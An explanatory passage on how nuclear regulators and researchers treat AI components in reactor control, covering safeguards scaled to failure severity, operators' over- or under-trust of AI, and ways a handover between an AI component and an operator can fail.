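
In a 2024 joint paper, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) classify AI systems by how autonomous they are and how serious a failure would be. When a failure could be serious, the safeguards needed depend on whether people have time to verify the output. If they do, a robust check may be enough. Otherwise, either the AI component has to work properly or more robust equipment has to limit the damage.

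The regulators also explain that a reactor operator may be a less effective safeguard for an AI component than for conventional equipment, because operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and recognise when it behaves wrongly, but cannot do this with most modern AI. Some operators will distrust the AI and second-guess its correct decisions, while others will get used to it being right and stop checking, as the Uber operator did.

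Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, analyse how a handover from the AI component to the operator can fail. The AI component may not detect that it needs help, or may request it too late. The operator may not respond, may take over without understanding the state of the plant, or may leave the transfer incomplete. Returning control to the AI component creates similar risks, for instance if the original fault is still present.

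Their list comes from analysis, so it does not show how often each failure would happen. Their one real example involved ordinary automation. At the American power station Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, an incomplete switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod let the reactor's power rise too far within about 40 seconds. A designer who relies on a handover therefore has to show that an operator can notice the request, understand the situation and complete the transfer in the time the plant allows, including on a quiet night shift after months without a handover.
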